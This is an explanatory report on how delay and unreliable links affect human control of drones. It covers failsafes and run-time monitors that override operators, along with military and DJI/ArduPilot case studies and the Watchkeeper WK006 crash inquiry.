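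Pang and colleagues found a related effect in simulations of a remotely controlled F-16 fighter flying to two waypoints. The aircraft completed fewer missions as latency increased or as the link worked for a smaller share of the time. With the link working all the time, the aircraft circled a waypoint endlessly at certain latencies, but a slightly shorter or longer delay could prevent this. A multicopter behaves very differently from an F-16, so the particular latencies do not carry over, but the result suggests that testing a system at one typical delay is not enough to show that it is safe at every shorter delay.

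People who control robots over delayed links often make one small movement, wait for the picture to show the result, then make the next. This prevents the swings because each command responds to a picture of a stationary robot. Operators can fly a multicopter this way because its flight controller can hold it in a hover while they wait. Pang and colleagues say the method is not possible with remotely piloted aircraft, which is true of an F-16 because it must keep moving to stay in the air.

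The drone uses battery charge while it waits. If each correction takes 1 second of movement and 5 seconds of waiting, six corrections take 36 seconds, which would be 30% of the estimated flight time for the drone in the three-site example.

### How military crews landed their drones

In a 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, described early US military drones that crews landed remotely with a delay of at least two seconds. Axios lists delayed communication as one of five problems she identified from the military's experience, along with poor controls, operator workload, training, and planning for emergencies.

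According to Air Force sources, a crew near the runway handled the Predator's take-off and landing over a direct radio link, while a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* reports that the local crew flew the aircraft within 25 miles of the base. A squadron commander told a military newsletter that a six-second satellite delay was the only reason for not flying the whole mission from Nevada. A pilot quoted by U.S. Air Forces Central said the delay was "not optimal" for take-off and landing.

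The two-second and six-second figures may differ because each person was counting different things. Signal travel through a geostationary satellite accounts for only about half a second of a full exchange, so most of either figure must come from something else, such as video processing, encryption or the operator's own response.

The Air Force sent local crews abroad to land Predators because of satellite delay. If those crews normally did the landing, the delay cannot explain most Predator landing accidents.

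Accident rates are also inconclusive. Cummings (2014) told a Senate committee in *The Future of Unmanned Aviation in the U.S. Economy* that drones were more than twice as likely as manned aircraft to have an accident in their first five years of operation, and 25% more likely after fifteen years. She called comparisons of cumulative rates "apples-to-oranges" because manned aviation had had a century to become safer.

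How poor the Predator's accident record looks depends heavily on the comparison. According to figures quoted in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018), the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to 2005, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack jets. The Predator's rate was almost nine times the A-10's, but its fleet had flown only about 141,000 hours by the end of that period, while the A-10 fleet had flown more than four million. Aircraft types generally have fewer accidents per hour as experience with them grows.

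At first, the drones' record was two to nine times worse. Delay may not explain the difference, because the Predator also had cheaper parts than a manned aircraft, confusing controls, and a pilot who could not feel the aircraft move. To isolate the effect of delay, someone would have to compare similar, equally mature drones landed with and without it.

The causes of individual accidents are more informative. Williams sorted US military drone accidents by cause. The table shows those that involved human factors, meaning mistakes by the crew or poor design of their controls and procedures:

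| Drone | How it landed | Human-factors accidents | Landing errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Pilot beside the runway, watching the aircraft | 15 | 7 |
| Pioneer | Pilot within sight of the aircraft | 68 | 46 |
| Predator | Pilot in a control station, using a forward camera | 8 | 1 |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 5 | 0 |

The Hunter and Pioneer had the most landing errors, although their pilots could see the aircraft directly. One reason is that left and right are reversed when an aircraft flies towards the person steering it. A fast link evidently does not make manual landing easy. The Predator had only one landing error among its eight accidents, while six involved mistakes in following procedures.

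Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) reports a larger set of Pentagon figures, in which 15% of Predator accidents happened during landing. By then the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in accidents, and the Pentagon attributed 36% of those losses to human error. The commander in Kandahar, describing crews on a local radio link, blamed crosswinds, keyboard controls and a camera view like "looking through a soda straw".

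The Army's Shadow drone landed automatically, guided by a radar on the ground. If a gust pushed it too far off its path, the system broke off the landing and tried again. A manager at the Shadow's manufacturer told Route Fifty that the system had flown more than 100,000 missions and caused very few landing incidents. However, Williams reports that in its early years the landing system failed in 6 of 24 accidents.

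Automatic landing can also fail in ways that no pilot would. In 2000, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas caused it to measure its height as 2 feet. When it was commanded to land, it descended 2 feet and shut down its engine.

A Pentagon official expected automatic landing and better control stations together to cut Predator losses by 25%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Landings accounted for only 15% of the accidents, so automatic landing could have provided most of that reduction only if it prevented nearly all landing accidents.

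The Air Force has since moved to automatic landing for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes a two-day test in July 2021, in which a crew at a base in Nevada used a satellite link to send a Reaper to two airfields in New Mexico. The crew marked reference points on the runway, using stored imagery on the first day and the aircraft's own camera on the second, and the aircraft then landed itself. White (2024) reports in *MQ-9 Reaper lands at Shaw AFB in historic first* that satellite-controlled landings were "becoming standard practice" by February 2024.

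Munguia writes in *SLR* (satellite launch and recovery) that the crew supervises the landing and can intervene "immediately". Over a satellite link, "immediately" has to mean after the control-loop delay, so the automatic system must be able to handle the landing alone for at least that long. These Air Force articles show that a crew can choose and survey a runway over a link too slow for manual landing, but they give no accident rates.

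### Commands from a link that comes and goes

A link that fails briefly and then recovers can be more dangerous than one that fails completely. A Predator was accelerating down a runway when it drifted left, and the pilot applied right rudder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two other ground transmitters were using the same or similar frequencies, and the aircraft lost the signal. It then began an automatic take-off, as its stored procedure required.

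The crew should then have blocked further commands, but the sensor operator was slow to do so. The link returned briefly and delivered the rudder command. The U.S. Air Force report says the command turned the aircraft sharply towards the right edge of the runway, where an automatic take-off was very unlikely to succeed. The link failed again, and the Predator ran onto rough ground and lost its landing gear.

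Williams describes a Shadow drone accident in which an old command went to the wrong aircraft. A crew commanded a damaged Shadow on the ground to stop its engine, but its antenna was broken and it did not receive the command. The control station kept the command pending until it received an acknowledgement. When the same crew took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent the command to that aircraft, which crashed.

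A link that stays up can also interfere with a drone's automatic return. In August 2021, the control station for a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, froze 14 hours into a flight. According to the Air Force's findings, summarised in Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the drone had a stored procedure for returning to base, but it stayed too high because the pilot did not cut the link. It missed the runway and crashed. If the pilot had cut the link, the drone would have descended on its normal approach.

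In each case the operator was left with partial control. The crew could no longer fly the aircraft properly, but an old command or an open connection could still disrupt what the aircraft was doing on its own.

### A ten-second wait for approval

Waiting for a perfectly good answer can also be dangerous. In the three-site example, site B was a better choice than site A because its total risk was 2.9%, compared with 5.0% for site A, even though site B was 90 seconds away and site A was 40.

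Suppose the drone hovers for 10 seconds while it waits for approval, using charge as fast as it would in flight. B now takes 100 seconds out of an estimated 120. With a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the chance of running out rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the total risk is:

0.159 × 0.30 + 0.841 × 0.01 = 5.6%

The risk for A stays near 5.0%, because 50 seconds is well within the battery's range. Even if the operator was right to approve B on the figures at the time of the request, the drone should go to A when the answer arrives. A request for approval should therefore state when the approval expires.

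While it waits, the drone can set off for B instead of hovering, and turn back if the operator objects. In the worst case, A lies in exactly the opposite direction. If the operator refused after 10 seconds, the drone would have flown for 20 seconds by the time it was back where it started, and the risk for A would still be only about 5.0%.

This makes a large difference when the operator knows something that the drone does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B has a danger that only the operator can recognise, and that this danger raises the risk of landing there from 1% to 30%. Without an operator, B has a total risk of 5.6% and the drone should choose A. Hovering for 10 seconds to ask does not help, because by then even a safe B is riskier than A. If the drone asks while flying towards B, it can continue nine times out of ten and turn back once. Its average risk is 0.9 × 2.9% + 0.1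 × 5.0%, or about 3.1%.

The calculation assumes that the operator always answers correctly within 10 seconds. In the same worst case, the risk of turning back to A would rise to 5.6% if the operator refused after 20 seconds, and to 9.0% after 30 seconds. So the operator's deadline should depend on the battery and the other sites within reach.

### Flying on Mars

No operator on Earth can steer a landing on Mars. Pang and colleagues put the communication delay at up to 20 minutes. Even when the planets are closest, a radio signal takes about three minutes to travel one way. In November 2022, an 18-second test flight by *Ingenuity*, NASA's small Mars helicopter, ended long before its first picture could have reached Earth.

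Flight 34 of NASA's Mars helicopter tested new landing software. Until then, the team on Earth had to find landing areas free of dangerous rocks, and such areas are scarce in Jezero Crater. With the update, the helicopter looked for the safest visible site during flight and moved to it before landing (NASA, *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant*, 2022). The update also gave it maps of the terrain's height. Without them, its navigation software could mistake a hill below for sideways movement, and the helicopter would veer off course as it tried to correct.

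*Ingenuity's Hazard Avoidance Capability*, a video from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows the software marking unsuitable ground in red and candidate sites in green. The pictures came from a 2021 flight, before the helicopter had the software. In the 2022 test, the helicopter only climbed 5 metres, hovered and landed, so neither the video nor the test is strong evidence of how well the software chose landing sites among rocks. Pilots on Earth still chose the destination, but they could accept rougher ground because they no longer had to find every rock in advance.

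*Ingenuity*'s last flight, in January 2024, failed for a different reason. NASA's investigators concluded that smooth sand had probably given the navigation camera too few features to track. The helicopter miscalculated its speed and hit the ground while moving sideways, and its rotor blades broke. Even when software can pick a safe landing spot, it still needs an accurate estimate of how the aircraft is moving relative to that spot.

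### What an operator can do in time

It is impractical for a person to steer through a long delay, but that does not make all human control impractical. The operator's tasks tolerate very different delays:

| Task | When the operator does it | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the descent | Continuously | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Approve a site while the drone hovers | During the emergency | A few seconds, at a cost in battery |
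| Veto a site while the drone flies there | During the emergency | Until the other sites become too risky to reach |
| Set limits, such as areas to avoid | Before the flight | Hours or days |
| Approve possible landing sites | Before the flight | Hours or days, as long as the sites have not changed |

Decisions the operator makes about landing sites before the flight do not depend on the link during an emergency. An operator can exclude a school playground in the morning, and the exclusion still applies after the link fails at noon. Even at an approved site, the drone has to check for people before it lands.

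In Marchbank's article, the pilot Mitchell Bannink distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who makes decisions at every stage, and a human "on the loop", who oversees a machine that can act without prior approval. A veto puts the operator on the loop, which suits a slow link better because the aircraft can keep moving while the message travels.

An operator can override the drone in time only if they are paying attention. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San José State University and NASA, told Marchbank that people are poor at monitoring automation when little is happening, and that an emergency can startle them. An operator who has watched an uneventful flight for three hours may need most of a 10-second deadline just to understand the question.

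In a simple veto system, the drone receives no reply if the operator agrees with its choice, if the operator has not noticed the message, or if the link is broken. The drone should therefore ask for a short confirmation instead of treating silence as consent. In the example with the hidden danger at B, if 10 seconds pass without any reply, turning back to A carries a risk of about 5.0%, compared with 5.6% for continuing to B.

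## When the aircraft can refuse or replace a command

When a command is late or doubtful, a drone's software can obey it, refuse it, or intervene in milder ways, as ordinary drones already do. The table orders the forms of machine override from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from DJI's (2025) manual for the Matrice 4, a series of professional quadcopters, and the last comes from ArduPilot's *Land Mode*.

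| Form | What happens to the command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The drone obeys but alerts the operator | It flies on into a zone that DJI marks for warnings |
| Delay | The drone waits for confirmation | It asks the operator to confirm the route in a zone with a higher warning level |
| Limit | The drone carries out part of the command | It slows down and hovers at the edge of a restricted zone |
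| Modify | The drone keeps the purpose but changes the path | It follows the control sticks but flies around an obstacle |
| Replace | The drone does something else | It flies home because the battery is low |
| Ignore | The command has no effect | It keeps descending when the operator raises the throttle |

A warning leaves the command intact, so it is only loosely an override. When the drone replaces a command, the operator can usually cancel the replacement. Repeating a command that the drone ignores has no effect.

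A mild intervention can still do harm. In the three-site example, a short delay made the better site the riskier one. At Poole, the pilot tried one control after another without discovering the hidden pitch limit. Over a slow link, each such attempt adds another control-loop delay. A drone should therefore report at once which command it has changed or refused, and why.

### DJI's low-battery stages

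DJI's drones override the operator more strongly as the battery runs down. The *Phantom 4 Pro / Pro+ User Manual* (DJI, 2018) describes how the camera drone gives a low-battery warning and then starts a ten-second countdown. If the operator does nothing, the drone flies home. The operator can cancel the return during the countdown, or later by pressing the return-to-home button.

The next stage begins when the battery holds only enough charge for the drone to descend from its current height. The drone then starts to land wherever it is. On the Phantom, the operator could stop this descent by pushing the throttle stick up, and then fly to a better spot. The manuals for two later models, the small Mini 2 (DJI, 2021) and the Matrice 4, no longer offer that choice:

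| Model | Low battery | Only enough charge to descend |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom 4 Pro (2018) | Returns home after ten seconds unless the operator cancels | Lands, but the operator can stop the descent and fly elsewhere |
| Mini 2 (2021) | Returns home unless the operator cancels | Lands; the operator cannot cancel but can steer |
| Matrice 4 (2025) | Returns home after a countdown unless the operator cancels | Lands; the operator cannot cancel but can steer and change the descent speed |

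On the Matrice 4, the operator can apparently postpone an automatic landing as well as steer it, but only by continuing to push the throttle stick up. DJI's manual also says that the throttle can lift the aircraft during the landing, and warns that holding the stick up will drain the battery and cause a crash.

Steering uses much less of the remaining charge than stopping the descent does. Suppose a drone is 60 metres up, sinks at 3 metres per second and has power for 20 seconds. If the operator steers it sideways at 5 metres per second while it descends, it can land anywhere within about 100 metres in still air. If the operator makes it hover for ten seconds first, the battery runs out when the drone is still 30 metres up. This is a good reason to allow steering and forbid cancelling the descent, provided the battery estimate is right and the operator can steer in time. With a control-loop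 delay of 5 seconds, the operator has time for three or four corrections during the descent.

DJI's landing protection can delay an automatic landing. The Phantom's downward sensors check the ground, and if it looks unsuitable, the drone hovers until the operator confirms the landing. It hovers even when the battery is critically low, and lands without confirmation only when the charge reaches 0%. Starting a descent that late is risky, and the battery may fail before the display reaches zero, as it did at Tilbury.

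A forum post by fans9639465a, the owner of a DJI Mavic Pro, describes what can happen when both rules apply. With 13% charge left, the drone began an automatic landing over a pine forest. The owner wanted to fly it another 190 feet (58 metres) to a dirt road, but the cancel button was grey and the controls did not respond. The drone hovered over the trees until the battery died, then dropped into the top of an 80-foot pine.

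This is one unverified account, and the owner's flight log suggests that the battery was failing, because the charge had dropped from 40% to 20% in about a minute. But the log also shows that the charge took about 20 seconds to fall from 13% to 10%. At 5 metres per second over the ground, the drone could have reached the road in 12 seconds. A headwind might have kept it below that speed. Even so, trying to reach the road offered some chance of success, unlike hovering over the same trees.

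A Matrice 4 also has to land if it is inside a restricted zone. A 100-second countdown starts, and when it ends the drone lands, even with a full battery. The operator can steer during the descent but cannot use the throttle or the return-to-home button. The rule protects the airspace, so the operator has to find safe ground, and the long countdown gives them time.

DJI has also changed what happens when a lost link recovers. The Phantom could return control to the operator as soon as the link was restored, but the Matrice 4 keeps flying home until the operator cancels. The newer rule is safer when the link is intermittent, because a brief reconnection could otherwise return control to an operator who is not ready for it.

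### What PX4 and ArduPilot leave to the operator

The two open-source autopilots let the owner choose most of these responses. With PX4's recommended battery setting, the drone warns the operator at the first of three charge levels, returns home at the second and lands at the third. It also turns back when the estimated flight time left falls to the time needed to get home, including the climb, the descent and a margin. PX4 does not cancel the return if the estimate later improves. This stops the drone from turning back and forth, but it also means that a single bad estimate can end a flight unless the operator steps in.

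The flight-time check can also be inactive without any warning from PX4. If PX4 measures the battery itself, it needs the battery's capacity to estimate the remaining flight time, and that setting is blank by default. Without the estimate, the check never triggers, and only the fixed battery levels protect the drone.

During an ordinary landing, a PX4 operator can take control by moving the sticks. By default, this does not work while PX4 is handling a critically low battery, so the operator has to select another flight mode. That is more deliberate than moving the sticks, but the operator can still override the aircraft, which DJI's forced landing does not allow.

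PX4's *Land Mode (Multicopter)* for version 1.18 describes how the operator regains control by moving the stick through half its range in about half a second. Holding the stick in one position has no effect. This suits an unreliable link, because a stick position that freezes during a dropout cannot trigger the handover.

ArduPilot's battery failsafe triggers when the voltage has stayed below a threshold for ten seconds, or when the remaining capacity falls below a set amount. The ten-second wait filters out brief drops, such as those during a hard climb. If the operator then takes back control, the failsafe will not trigger again on that flight, which leaves the aircraft without automatic battery protection unless the owner has set a second, lower threshold. With two thresholds, a reasonable setup is to return home at the first and land at the second.

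By default, the operator of an ArduPilot drone can move it sideways while it is landing, but the throttle has no effect. The owner can change one setting so that a high throttle cancels the landing, and another so that the drone ignores sideways commands. Two drones with the same autopilot can therefore respond differently to the same stick movement, so an operator who borrows one needs to know how the owner set it up.

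Failsafes can also override a correct command. *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a drone almost a kilometre from home with about 60 seconds of battery left. The operator orders it to land. Just before touchdown the drone loses contact with the ground control station (GCS), and its lost-link failsafe makes it climb and head for home. The operator orders it to land again, and this repeats until the battery runs out and the drone crashes.

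The lost-link failsafe interrupts a landing that the drone could complete and starts a flight beyond its ability. ArduPilot's option to continue a landing despite any failsafe should prevent this, but the owner must enable it before the emergency. In another forum post, *Could not land! Forced crash as I fought for control*, a glider pilot blames the crash on a battery failsafe that switched the aircraft back to return-to-home each time the voltage crossed the threshold. Neither post is an accident investigation, but both show why designers should test failsafes in combination, including what happens when the operator cancels one and it triggers again.

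### Waiting for a late command

None of these battery rules accounts for whether an operator's answer is already on its way. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, designed software that does, but for collision avoidance. When another aircraft approaches, the operator wants to choose how to avoid it, but the exchange with the ground takes between 0.2 and 10 seconds. The drone can also avoid the aircraft on its own, so the software has to determine how long the drone can safely wait for the operator's command.

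Before the flight, a computer prepares a wait map covering 72,000 combinations of the two aircraft's relative positions and movements. For each combination it compares waiting with evading, one second at a time. Evading scores zero. Waiting scores:

score = 1 − the smaller of (1,220 ÷ horizontal miss distance) and (122 ÷ vertical separation)

Distances are in metres, and the horizontal miss distance is the predicted horizontal distance between the aircraft when they pass. If the other aircraft would pass 610 metres away horizontally with a height difference of 61 metres, both fractions are 2, so waiting scores −1 and evading is better. If it would pass 2,440 metres away horizontally, waiting scores at least 0.5 whatever the height difference.

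The other aircraft might turn, climb or change speed. Using a method called a Markov decision process, the computer weights each possibility by its probability and adds up the scores over the following seconds, counting later scores less. It then estimates the average time before the aircraft would come too close, which was usually 5 to 10 seconds and ranged from 1 to 40.

In flight, the software follows these steps:

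1. If no command has arrived, the drone keeps to its course while the map gives it at least 4 more seconds and no loss of safe separation is imminent. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over.
2. If a command arrives and is still safe, the drone carries it out.
3. If a command arrives but is no longer safe, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn.
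4. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, such as a right turn instead of a left, and then for any safe manoeuvre.

Tabassum and Bai call the last two steps blending, but the software replaces the operator's command with the closest safe one it can find rather than averaging the two commands.

An earlier version was tested in 1,000 simulated encounters with a constant delay. *Detect-and-Avoid with delayed pilot commands*, a project page for a 2020 paper by Tabassum, Bai and Craig Kleski, reports that the drone always kept a safe separation and received 21% more of the operator's commands than a drone whose onboard system did not wait.

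The 2021 study simulated 10,000 encounters for each configuration. With variable delays averaging 5 seconds, the onboard system took over for lack of a command 10,278 times with the wait map and 87,153 times without it. The drone received 16% more commands with the map, and there were no near mid-air collisions. Outright overrides fell from 7,564 to zero, but the software changed 68,019 commands by blending, a milder form of override.

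Fewer encounters involved a loss of safe separation, but the share of flight data recorded during such losses rose from 0.016% to 0.019%. These losses were brief and mild by the study's standard. However, the study calculates risk per flight hour by dividing these shares by the total simulated hours. This does not give a true hourly rate, because simulating twice as many similar flights would halve the result without making any of them safer. The study's description of the risk as "remote" therefore has little support.

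The simulated operator was also a computer model that chose manoeuvres with standard avoidance software. It had none of the outside knowledge that can make a human answer worth waiting for. The study measured how many commands arrived and how the drone used them, but not whether the operator's choices were better than the drone's. So the results suggest that a drone can wait with little loss of safety, but they give no evidence that waiting makes the flight safer.

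### A wait map for landing

To use this method for landing, designers would have to replace the other aircraft's movements with the remaining flight time, the distance to each site and the risk of landing there. The three-site example gives a very small wait map. It shows how long the drone can hover before flying to site B becomes riskier than flying to site A:

| Estimated flight time left | Longest wait |
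|---|---|
| 110 s | None |
| 120 s | 8 s |
| 130 s | 18 s |
| 150 s | 38 s |

The time available for waiting can increase if an approaching aircraft turns away, but when the battery sets the limit, every second of hovering takes a second off the wait. The 4-second threshold can therefore make the drone leave too early. With 120 seconds of flight time left, the drone could wait 8 seconds. After just over 4 seconds, however, the map would allow less than 4 more, and the drone would leave for A. It would then miss an answer that took 5 seconds, although there was time to use it. For landing, the software should compare the remaining wait with the time until the answer is due, because both shrink as the drone waits.

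The scores would also have to change. In the traffic model, evading ends the encounter with no penalty, but landing at A still carries a 5% risk. If the software scored that risk as zero, the drone would stop waiting too early.

Blending is the hardest part to adapt. A sharper left turn is an obvious substitute for a left turn, but a particular field may have none. If the operator chose the field to keep the drone away from a school playground, the nearest alternative could be the playground itself. The operator would need to send the reason along with the choice, for example by marking the playground as forbidden. If the field turned out to be occupied, the software could then pick another site that still avoids the playground.

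### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks what the main software or the operator is doing and switches to a stored safe action before the aircraft crosses a limit. Engineers cannot test a neural network in every situation it might meet, but the monitor and the safe action are simple enough to test much more thoroughly, so engineers can rely on them even if they do not fully trust the main software.

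The monitor has to act while the safe action can still work. At a geofence, that means while the drone still has room to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A drone flying at 12 metres per second that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs 24 metres to stop. If it takes half a second to react, it travels 6 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to act at least 30 metres before the boundary.

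PX4's documentation for version 2.0 describes a pair of geofences, one inside the other. By default, the drone hovers when it reaches the inner one. The outer one can trigger a more drastic response, such as ending the flight. PX4 recommends a gap between them at least as wide as the stopping distance, with extra room for tailwind and position errors, but the software does not check that the gap is wide enough.

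PX4 also refuses a command to fly to a point outside the inner geofence. It checks only the destination, so it can accept a command whose route crosses a forbidden area. The inner geofence would then have to stop the drone on the way.

The same principle applies to the battery:

take over when usable flight time ≤ time needed to reach and land at the safe site + margin

If site A is 40 seconds away and the standard deviation of the battery estimate is 20 seconds, a margin of 40 seconds leaves about a 2% chance of running out of battery on the way. The monitor would take over when the estimate fell to 80 seconds. If the operator flew the drone farther out, so that site A was 60 seconds away, the monitor would take over at 100 seconds.

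A safe action is much harder to define when the battery is nearly empty. Hovering works at a geofence because it gives the operator time to decide, but on a nearly empty battery it ends in a fall. Home may be out of reach, as it was at Poole. Landing straight down takes the least energy, but the drone might be over a crowd. Stopping the motors is even more dangerous for anyone below, unless the drone has a parachute.

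No single stored action is therefore safe everywhere. The monitor has to keep at least one acceptable landing site within reach throughout the flight and take over before the last one goes out of range. This protects against an operator who flies too far or responds too late, but not fully against a sudden fault, such as a battery coming loose, which can put every acceptable site out of reach at once. The drone would then have to steer towards the least dangerous ground it can reach on the way down.

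A monitor also depends on correct measurements. The false charge reading at Tilbury would have kept a monitor from acting, and the false low reading in Jersey would have triggered one unnecessarily. The cross-check between two charge estimates that DJI added after Tilbury is a kind of run-time monitor.

### Automatic takeovers with a pilot aboard

Some crewed aircraft already take control from their pilots in an emergency. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter works as a run-time monitor. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and checks that path against a stored terrain map. At the last safe moment to pull up, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control. It can save a pilot who is disoriented or has passed out during a hard turn. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch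 on the control stick.

The system acts only after a pilot flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying. The decision is also much simpler than for a drone with a failing battery, because a fighter can almost always escape by climbing, while the drone has to land and needs safe ground.

An automatic landing is a closer comparison. In December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado after a pressurization problem. AVweb's *Skyryse Plans 'Universal' Autoland for Helicopters, Airplanes* reports that the aircraft used Garmin's Autoland, a system that chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A pilot can disengage Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

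The flight shows that an aircraft can complete an automatic landing in a real emergency, but one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail. Autoland also chooses among airports with known runways, so it does not have to judge whether a patch of grass is safe. The company Skyryse is still developing a similar system for helicopters, which can land away from runways. That would be closer to a drone's task.

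Pilots in both aircraft can disengage the system without a communication delay, but a drone operator's cancellation has to cross the command link. With a control-loop delay of 5 seconds, an operator could not cancel a last-second manoeuvre like the F-16's before it was largely over. A 40-second descent leaves more time, provided the drone notifies the operator at the start and still has enough charge to reach another site when the cancellation arrives.

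## When the operator switches off the aircraft's protections

Automatic protections can also be wrong, and an operator who thinks they are may want to switch them off. In 2014 and 2015, two of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones crashed after a control called master override had disabled their automatic checks. The Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres and a maximum mass of 500 kilograms. It lands itself, while a crew in a ground control station sends it commands. Both aircraft dived into the ground because their software had registered a touchdown while they were still in the air.

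The most detailed account is *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an investigation of the second crash by the Defence Safety Authority, the Ministry of Defence's safety body.

### Detecting touchdown without a wheel switch

After touchdown, Watchkeeper's software pushes the nose wheel onto the runway so that the aircraft can steer. Doing this in the air would put the aircraft into a dive, so the software must detect when the wheels are on the ground.

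A switch on the landing gear can detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. A prototype had one, but Thales, the main contractor, removed it. Similar switches had failed on the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's predecessor, and rough landing strips could easily damage them. The production aircraft had a switch on its nose leg, but the landing software did not use it; the switch only kept the targeting laser and radar from operating on the ground.

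Instead, the software inferred touchdown from two laser altimeters and the motion sensors:

1. When the altimeters read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second, the software starts checking for a touchdown.
2. If the aircraft's motion matches that of a landing, the software registers a touchdown.
3. If the aircraft then feels lighter than normal, the software registers a bounce and displays "Air Jump".
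4. The next firm upward push ends the bounce, and the software registers the aircraft as on the ground.

The motion test in the second step relies on two things that happen in a normal landing. The runway pushes the main wheels up, and the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. The software combines them like this:

upward push − pitch rate > 7

The upward push is the acceleration beyond normal gravity, in metres per second squared. The pitch rate, in degrees per second, is negative when the nose is dropping. If a landing gives a push of 4 while the nose drops at 5 degrees per second, the result is 4 − (−5), or 9, and the software registers a touchdown.

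A fast enough pitch down can pass the touchdown test without any push from the ground. Suppose the aircraft dips in flight, so that the push is −4, and the nose drops at 12 degrees per second. The result is −4 − (−12), or 8, which also counts as a touchdown. The dip reduces the aircraft's apparent weight, which counts as a bounce. When the aircraft levels out, its apparent weight rises again, which can count as settling on the runway. A dip in the air can therefore pass all the motion tests, and only the height reading in the first step prevents a false touchdown detection.

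### What master override disabled

The software monitored each approach and aborted it if something went wrong. The aircraft then climbed away to a set point, and the crew received a message giving the reason. The inquiry lists 20 conditions that could trigger an abort, such as drifting too far from the runway's centreline, flying too close to the ground or losing contact with the control station.

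One condition was a timeout. Once the software started checking for a touchdown, the aircraft had about 2.8 seconds to land and start rolling freely. If it did not, the software aborted the landing and displayed "Land Status Timeout". Any abort also reset the aircraft's status to "in air", which cleared a false touchdown.

Crews could disable 12 of the 20 conditions individually, but not the timeout. To stop the timeout from ending an approach, they had to use master override, which also disabled the other 19 conditions. The aircraft would then try to land regardless of the automatic checks' results, though the crew could still abort manually. By comparison, an operator who cancels a DJI drone's return home cancels a single action.

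The labels on two of the individual overrides were also swapped. The one labelled "altitude deviation" disabled the check for flying too close to the ground, and the one labelled "ground proximity" disabled the check for leaving the vertical path. This was a known fault, and the crew's reference cards listed "altitude deviation" as the override to select when landing in low cloud.

### Three approaches in fog

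On 2 November 2015, WK006 took off from Boscombe Down in southern England on a training flight. Visibility on the ground was 150 metres. The forecast suggested it might improve in the afternoon, but it barely did. When the crew brought the aircraft back, the ground radar that normally guides a landing was not working, so the aircraft used satellite positioning, an accepted backup.

Before the first approach, the crew selected the "altitude deviation" override. At 15:38 the aircraft reached the connect point, where the landing sequence begins, and the laser altimeters switched on. The aircraft was roughly 110 metres up, but the altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres because cloud just below it reflected their beams. The software started checking for a touchdown, detected none in time and aborted the landing. The override had disabled the ground-proximity check, which would otherwise have reacted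 to the false readings.

The crew then repeated the landing command, expecting the aircraft to resume its approach. Instead it turned towards the start of the landing route. They aborted manually six seconds later, and it flew back to the go-around point.

At 15:42 much the same thing happened at the connect point. The aircraft was above its planned descent path and pitched down to meet it, and this time the software registered a touchdown and a bounce. The timeout ended the approach and cleared the false touchdown.

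The crew discussed the problem with the authorising officer, who had approved the flight, and selected master override less than three minutes after the second abort. The recorded data show what happened on the final approach:

| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46 | 110 m (362 ft) | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 m because of cloud, and the software starts checking for a touchdown |
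| 15:49:47 | Descending | The nose drops, and the software registers a touchdown and a bounce |
| 15:49:49 | Descending | The landing times out, but master override prevents an abort |
| 15:49:50 | 99 m (325 ft) | The software registers the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:26 | 41 m (136 ft) | The altimeters disagree, but master override prevents an abort |
| 15:50:47 | 7 m (23 ft) | The tail surfaces push the nose down |
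| 15:50:48 | Ground level | The aircraft hits the runway at an angle of 35 degrees |

The software registered the aircraft as on the ground when it was still at 325 feet, but the aircraft descended normally for the next 57 seconds. The false status had no visible effect until the aircraft reached the height for its final landing manoeuvre. The software then skipped ahead to the actions that follow a touchdown and commanded the nose down at 23 feet.

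WK006 slid about 120 metres along the runway and was beyond economical repair. Nobody was hurt. The ground team called "crash, crash, crash" over the radio, but the fog was so thick that they could not give the fire service an exact location.

### Why the crew chose the override

The aborts happened because the altimeters had registered cloud as the ground, not because of a real danger at the connect point. While these false readings continued, the aircraft could not land with its protections on, so the crew were right that the system was blocking a landing it should have allowed.

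But the crew did not have to land at once. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The captain felt under pressure to finish within the crew's duty period, which had about three hours left. Their runway slot ended at 16:00, but no other flights were due and the airfield would probably have extended it. The crew also thought air traffic control was becoming impatient, although the inquiry found nothing in the recordings to support that.

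Darkness was a better reason to hurry, because the sun set at 16:43 and neither the crew nor the ground team was familiar with recovering the aircraft at night. Waiting might not have brought clearer weather either, since the latest airfield forecast gave a low probability of improvement. But even half an hour would have given them time to ask why the aircraft kept aborting. They could have contacted the manufacturer, which had dealt with a false touchdown on another Watchkeeper a year earlier.

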